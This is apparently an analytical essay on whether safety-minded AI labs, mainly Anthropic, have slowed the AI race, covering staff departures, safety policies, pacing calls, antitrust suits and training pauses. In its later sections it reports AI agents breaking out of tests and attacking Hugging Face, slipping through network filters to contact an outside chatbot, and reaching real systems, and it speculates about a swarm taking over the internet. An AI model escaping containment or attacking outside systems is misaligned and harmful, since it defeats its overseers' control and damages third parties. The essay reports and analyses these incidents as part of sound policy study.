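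The list of signatories is hard to interpret. It includes the economist Oliver Hart, who helped develop the idea of amoral drift, and researchers who want a halt to superintelligence. But it also includes Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. People who disagree about whether AI is dangerous can't all object to Anthropic for the same reason. But the nonprofit's director, Dan Hendrycks, says they share a fear of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". That fear resembles the worry that every lab overrates its own safety, and it applies to Anthropic even if its founders are sincere.

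Nate Soares, who also signed, makes a narrower criticism in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He isn't sure whether it is right to build a deadly technology because one can do it more safely than others, but he is sure that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it. Amodei's public call for a slowdown counts in his favor by this standard. Soares thinks Amodei still falls short, and complains that he changed the subject when a television interviewer asked whether AI could kill everyone.

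### Bengio's call to leave

*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, October 2026) addresses researchers who trained with Bengio or on his work. He concedes that there are good reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Similarly, in Gan's model, better safety leads the labs to race harder. Bengio also rejects each company's claim that it has to get there first because only it would use the technology morally. He says no company or country is prepared to build such AI safely.

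Bengio offers an alternative in LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal in 2025, which is trying to develop AI that is safe by design. The governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work, but Anthropic raised about 450 times as much in its share offering. Bengio says time and people are what LawZero lacks, and departures from the labs could give it both.

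The best reply is that the most careful people would leave and the labs would carry on. Benton reports that many safety researchers feel trapped, because they believe less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Suppose the careful lab has an even chance of winning, and the departures raise the risk if it wins from 10 to 15 percent. The total risk then rises by 2.5 percentage points. If each year of delay lowers the risk by two points, the departures would have to delay AI by 15 months to offset that increase, unless the people who left did enough good elsewhere.

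The effect of a researcher's departure depends largely on what they work on. Losing someone who makes models more capable slows the lab, at least until it finds a replacement, while losing a safety researcher may make the lab more dangerous without slowing it. Karnofsky himself expects that an exodus would slow AI mainly because many people work on capabilities for the sake of safety. Bengio's call is therefore most persuasive for them, and least persuasive for people who make the lab's systems safer without making them more capable.

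The number of people who leave also matters. A lab with thousands of applicants can replace one researcher quickly, but it would struggle to replace its best hundred in the same month. Bengio's call could succeed if many people answered it together, even if each person who answered it alone would achieve very little.

### Does a careful lab legitimize the race?

Some critics worry more about what a safety-motivated lab seems to endorse by taking part in the race than about what it builds. If people who fear that AI could kill everyone are building it anyway, the public may conclude that the danger can't be very serious or that nothing can be done about it. Jacob Coxon told *Time* that colleagues at Anthropic accepted the race with something close to resignation and tried to do their own part of it as safely as possible. Carlsmith worries that when safety researchers join a lab, outsiders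 will trust its commitment to safety more than they should. He published his reservations partly to prevent that.

By late 2026, Anthropic had lost much of its credibility in vouching for the industry, at least among specialists. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He said many researchers he knows consider it the company most likely to get everyone killed.

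A defender can reply that warnings are more credible from a company that loses by giving them. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* cites the companies' own admission that their products pose catastrophic risks. Bengio would have had a weaker case without a frontier lab that talks openly about extinction. He also told the Council that the companies follow this admission by saying they are locked in a race, which makes their warning an excuse.

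This disagreement matters a great deal because a common rule could lower the risk much more than a careful competitor can. Suppose competition raises the rival's risk to 25 percent. With the careful lab in the race, the total risk is 17.5 percent, which is 2.5 points lower than with the rival alone. Suppose also that a binding international rule would bring the risk down to 4 percent. If the lab's presence made the race look respectable enough to eliminate a 16 percent chance of such a rule, that would cancel the 2.5-point gain. But if the lab's warnings made the rule 16 percentage points more likely, the gain would almost double.

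## Have safety motives changed what the labs did?

A lab's actions are better evidence of its motives than its statements, but the same action can have several motives. To sort them out, it helps to ask whether the lab gave something up by acting, whether rivals followed, and whether a lab that cared only about profit would have done the same.

If an action required no sacrifice, it is weak evidence of how much the lab cares about safety. If rivals ignored the action or took advantage of it, it may have shifted development to other labs without slowing the race. And if a lab seeking only profit would have done the same, the mission made no difference, however much the lab gave up. The answers in the last column below are judgments, because nobody has seen these labs run purely for profit.

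| Action | Cost to the lab | Did rivals follow? | Would a profit-maximizer have done it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps its first Claude unreleased, 2022 | Very large in hindsight | No, OpenAI released ChatGPT | Probably not |
| Anthropic promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind, 2023 | None unless the promise applied | Partly | Possibly, to head off regulation |
| Anthropic adds strict biological safeguards, 2025 | Some lost sales | Yes, or they acted independently | A milder version |
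| Anthropic supports state safety laws, 2025–26 | Political risk | The laws apply to them too | Possibly |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos, until June 2026 | Part of a lead of several months | Unclear | Perhaps for a shorter time |
| OpenAI pauses training, August and September 2026 | Some research time | Anthropic paused some training after its own incidents | Quite possibly |
| Four labs endorse a slower pace, September 2026 | Almost none | Yes, within a day | Yes, especially the leader |
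| Anthropic delays its next model, November 2026 | At least six weeks | Too early to tell | Possibly |

### The chatbot that Anthropic kept back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. It chose to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it, as it explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* in March 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following March it had become one of the fastest-growing consumer products ever. Anthropic began offering Claude to the public that month, after other companies' products had come closer to matching it.

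The decision looks very expensive now, but Anthropic couldn't have known that. Even OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a "research preview" and did not expect such demand. Anthropic was also only about a year old and had few people to run a consumer product. Its explanation is still plausible, though Anthropic is the only source for it.

If Claude would have set off the same boom as ChatGPT, Anthropic's decision to hold it back delayed the boom by roughly half a year. But the unreleased model may also have hurried OpenAI. In November 2023, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI's leaders rushed ChatGPT out partly because they had heard that Anthropic was building a chatbot. They could more easily hear rumors about the chatbot than learn that Anthropic was holding it back.

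### The restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic's delayed release of Mythos is the clearest recent case of a lab giving up sales. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026, and in April it announced that only selected partners working on cyber defense could use Mythos Preview. It made Mythos-class models generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If that lead was six months, for example, the four-month wait used up two-thirds of it.

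A company without a mission might also have waited. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer that doesn't know how much harm its system will do. The developer can sell to everyone immediately, or try the system on a limited group and then decide whether to release or withdraw it. Testing is valuable when uncertainty is high and the developer can still reverse the release. A developer may therefore choose to test without any regulation, although it tests less than would be best for society because it doesn't fully count the harm to outsiders. Guerreiro and colleagues now cite Mythos as an example of this behavior, which they say people often found implausible when the model was first presented. Their model has only one developer, though, and a rival would make waiting less attractive.

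It is hard to infer a lab's motive from such a decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that waiting would cost a lab $3 billion in profit but remove the risk of a cyberattack that would cost the lab $50 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, and everybody else $100 billion. A profit-maximizer would wait if it put the chance of an attack above 6 percent, while a lab that counted everybody's losses equally would wait if it put the chance above 2 percent. Waiting distinguishes the two only if the lab's estimate was between 2 and 6 percent, and outsiders don't know the estimate. A lab that gave other people's losses a tenth of the weight of its own would have a threshold of 5 percent, which is hard to tell apart from a profit-maximizer's.

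The restriction also applied only to customers, so Anthropic's own researchers could keep using Mythos. Any slowdown would have come indirectly, through lost revenue, and Anthropic could do research on computers that weren't serving customers.

### The rest of Amodei's list

The decision about Mythos was one of nine costly decisions that Amodei listed in his October 2026 reply to Calvin. Mowshowitz reprints the reply and agrees that the decisions cost Anthropic a lot. Amodei points out that critics could suggest an ulterior motive for each of them. Mowshowitz doesn't believe any was a scheme, but he thinks circumstances forced several of the decisions.

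The biological safeguards pass the tests best. Amodei says they are so strict that biologists joke about them and rivals use them as a selling point against Anthropic. Any large company would want to stop its product from helping to make a weapon, but it would have less reason to annoy legitimate customers this much. Anthropic introduced its stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI put comparable ones on its ChatGPT agent in July. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic, or its models may have reached a similar level of danger around the same time.

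Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's request to remove guardrails, and lost business as a result. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within about a day, which it said contained similar limits. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic would give up money for a principle, but it does little to show that one lab's refusal changes what the customer can buy.

Two more of Anthropic's decisions were attempts to slow Chinese rivals rather than Anthropic itself. It stopped selling to companies under Chinese control, wherever they are based, which by Amodei's account cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. It also supports restrictions on exports of advanced chips. These make it harder for Chinese labs to compete, which would suit a profit-maximizer as well as a lab with a saviour premium. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has stopped supporting the export restrictions.

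Anthropic's political work is harder to classify. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that the company had supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. He argued that the risks now called for binding rules like those for aircraft, including tests before release. He says that supporting California's law, SB 53, was politically risky and that Anthropic wanted a stronger version. A profit-maximizing Anthropic could have supported the law too, because it already published much of what the law required and its rivals would have to catch up. But if such a law makes every lab safer, it does more good than a voluntary standard that rivals can ignore, whatever Anthropic's motive was.

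The last two items are long safety reports and the gift of 5 percent of the company's shares to its Public Benefit Fund. Outsiders can check the reports. Mowshowitz notes that METR questioned the method behind one of Anthropic's risk reports but agreed that the risk was low. The gift was large, but it has no obvious effect on how fast or how carefully Anthropic builds AI.

None of the nine decisions directly limited how quickly Anthropic could build its next model. Calvin's own list of nine began with four things that had the opposite effect: a team to design Anthropic's own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing, heavy spending on using AI to speed up research, and the reported use of Claude to lead 26 percent of AI development tasks. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and predated his call for a slower pace. That answers the charge of hypocrisy, but it also means Anthropic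 had been acting much like an ordinary company in the part of its business most relevant to the race.

### How safety policies spread

The best evidence that Anthropic influenced its rivals is the spread of written safety policies. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the company committed to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind.

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework three months later. Under it, OpenAI would release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was no higher than "medium", and would stop developing it if that risk was "critical". Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The company listed abilities that would call for stronger protections, but said only that it might pause development in response. It planned to have the framework working by early 2025.

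The order of publication fits Amodei's account of a race to the top, but all three labs were under the same outside pressure. METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped develop the idea of such policies and was promoting it. The British government asked leading labs for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before a second summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised governments to publish similar ones. Anthropic showed that a company could write such a policy and keep operating, which probably made it easier for the governments to ask for them. But even without Anthropic, Google and OpenAI might have published something similar a few months later.

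In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that practices also spread through recruiting. When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because labs compete fiercely for staff, but the evidence is Amodei's own impression. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that candidates might exaggerate their interest in a practice to look like a good fit for Anthropic.

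### How the promises loosened

Labs can copy exceptions as well as safeguards. When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own contribution to the total risk would then be small. In April 2025, OpenAI adopted a similar clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

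Such a clause makes sense for a single lab, because strict safeguards achieve less when a dangerous alternative is freely available. But if every leading lab has one, a single careless release allows them all to relax their safeguards.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when the third version of its policy dropped the commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Calvin also objected to a second, weaker document, the "frontier compliance framework", which he said had no binding rules on using AI inside the company. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

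Anthropic has also argued that a pause by one lab would achieve little. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes the company, from the newsletter The Deep View, as saying that such a pause "would change who the front-runner is". This is a reasonable prediction if rivals would carry on. By the same reasoning, the old promise was least likely to survive in a close race with inadequate safeguards, which was the situation it was written for. Anthropic had apparently never had to stop because of the promise, so keeping it had required little sacrifice until then, and a profit-maximizer would also have dropped it at that point.

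### Founding a lab to fix the race

A safety motive can affect the race more by creating a new competitor than by changing how an existing one behaves. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. They founded OpenAI that December. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI five years later because they didn't trust its leaders with safety, and Musk, who had also come to distrust OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023. Three of today's leading American labs therefore began at least partly in response to an existing lab.

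Anthropic has grown fast enough to give its rivals a strong reason to hurry. According to *Two Anthropics*, investors valued the company at $183 billion in September 2025 and $380 billion five months later, and its revenue had grown about tenfold in each of three years.

Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. By 2021 the company had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but chose not to release it. After ChatGPT appeared, Google released its own chatbot within four months and merged its two main AI laboratories a month later. Google already had the people, money and technology, so competition from OpenAI probably explains much of the change.

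Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but he believes that Anthropic's record justifies its strategy. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic leads others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward higher safety standards, and that this does more harm than good if even the highest standards aren't safe enough. He also notes Amodei's remark that a lab can still raise standards, though somewhat less effectively, when it isn't in the lead.

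Still, if Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made it faster, more careful, or both. If nobody had founded OpenAI, investors might have backed another challenger once the value of language models became obvious.

### The September 2026 calls to slow down

By the summer of 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI might soon automate AI research and outrun anyone's ability to control it. It said that every company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The signatories did not promise to slow down if those tools were developed.

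Amodei followed on September 12 with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test that summer and attacked the company Hugging Face. He thought a more capable swarm with similar flaws might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

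His plan had three steps, with different conditions:

- Each lab would give outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
- Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. This would need coordination, and some of it would need government support.
- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify them, while the United States kept its controls on chip exports.

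Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support the same day. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the whole sequence took nine hours. Agreement on that scale was new, but the four labs gave up very little by agreeing. The only step Anthropic took alone was to let evaluators in, which could make a later slowdown easier to verify but doesn't slow anything by itself. METR had already investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI in August, so outside scrutiny wasn't entirely Anthropic's idea.

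A leader can also profit from a slowdown that applies to everyone. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares. Amodei himself presented coordinated pacing as having the advantage that it wouldn't sacrifice the labs' commercial position or America's lead. It would be harder to suspect a lab that was behind of self-interest, because although it might want the time to catch up, it would also have to give up the chance to overtake.

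China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026). It had an obvious reason to object, since continued export controls would preserve the American lead during a slowdown.

### The antitrust problem

Antitrust law normally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back a product. Amodei asked the US government to mediate or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety rules but replied that the labs didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work.

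On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. The plaintiffs argue that the companies in effect agreed on September 12 to develop AI more slowly than competition would have required, and that this reduces the value of the subscriptions they pay for. They object to private agreements among rivals, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their lead lawyer says that leaving AI safety to private agreements could get everyone killed.

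The law therefore allows one lab to hold back alone, which achieves the least in most race models, but threatens restraint in which all labs follow a common rule, which achieves the most. American antitrust law mainly targets agreements, though, so a lab may generally follow a rival's lead if it decides to do so independently. The pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe requires only that firms can see and respond to each other's speed, without a contract. But the plaintiffs treat public statements of support as evidence of an agreement, which could make executives wary of replying to each other at all.

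An antitrust waiver looked unlikely. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies, and President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. The White House was more receptive to outside evaluators. According to Amodei, its Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to those Anthropic had taken.

### Has any lab slowed down?

OpenAI paused some of its training in August, before the September calls, after the attack on Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). On September 25 it announced another pause because its improved security had again proved insufficient, Kahn reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026).

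The second pause covered training and testing OpenAI's newest models, as well as running them with access to tools. ChatGPT and the company's other public services continued as normal. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) attributes the pause to an incident on September 20, when an agent got through a gap in the network filters and contacted an outside chatbot. Automatic monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes. OpenAI decided to abandon the training run and start a new one with more safety measures, so it lost some finished work as well as time. The pauses were real interruptions, but OpenAI was responding to accidents in its own systems, and a careful company seeking only profit would also have reason to investigate why its agents kept escaping.

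After a review of more than 141,000 test runs, Anthropic also disclosed three cases in which its models had reached real systems outside a test. It moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused nonessential training.

Anthropic's most deliberate slowdown was postponing the start of its next model's main training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei announced the delay on November 30 and said the company would extend it if security wasn't good enough by January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) quotes him saying that no incident had prompted the delay. The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

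This is the strongest evidence in the table of voluntary restraint in research. It delayed development itself, nine months after Anthropic had dropped any obligation to do so and in the same month that the company sold shares to the public. But Anthropic also had commercial reasons to fix its 18,000 security problems. Investors didn't seem alarmed, since the shares were up about 8 percent in early trading that day, though other news may have moved them.

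Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for capability research for 14 days after training it. Amodei had recommended waiting 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would then add up to 12 weeks, whereas waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei had wanted in September.

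Even 12 weeks is an upper limit, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make research 20 percent faster, waiting two weeks for it would delay progress by less than three days. The delay grows as new models speed up research more, which is the situation the wait is meant for.

A lab can also move more slowly than it planned and still move faster than it used to. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If a generation of models used to take six months and now takes three, a six-week delay would stretch it to four and a half months, still less than before.

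### The missing comparison

Every answer in the table depends on what would have happened if the lab had acted differently. If Anthropic had released Mythos in April, attackers might have caused enormous damage, or defenders might have fixed the same flaws a little sooner. If Anthropic had never written a safety policy, governments might have asked for one anyway.

The size of the effect on speed is just as uncertain. On a generous count, Anthropic's restraint has delayed AI by about eight months: half a year for the first Claude, six weeks for the next model and two weeks for the first waiting period. If Anthropic's founding and growth sped AI up by more than that, AI is arriving sooner because of Anthropic, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the speedup. Even a reliable estimate wouldn't show whether Anthropic has made AI safer, because a rival might otherwise have built the same AI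 with weaker safeguards.

Rivals' reactions to the postponed training could provide better evidence than most of the earlier cases, because Anthropic announced the delay and was not forced into it by an accident of its own. A rival could treat the delay as an opening and bring its next model forward, or follow Anthropic's example and lengthen its own safety work. To tell which had happened, an outsider would need to know the rival's original schedule, which labs rarely publish.
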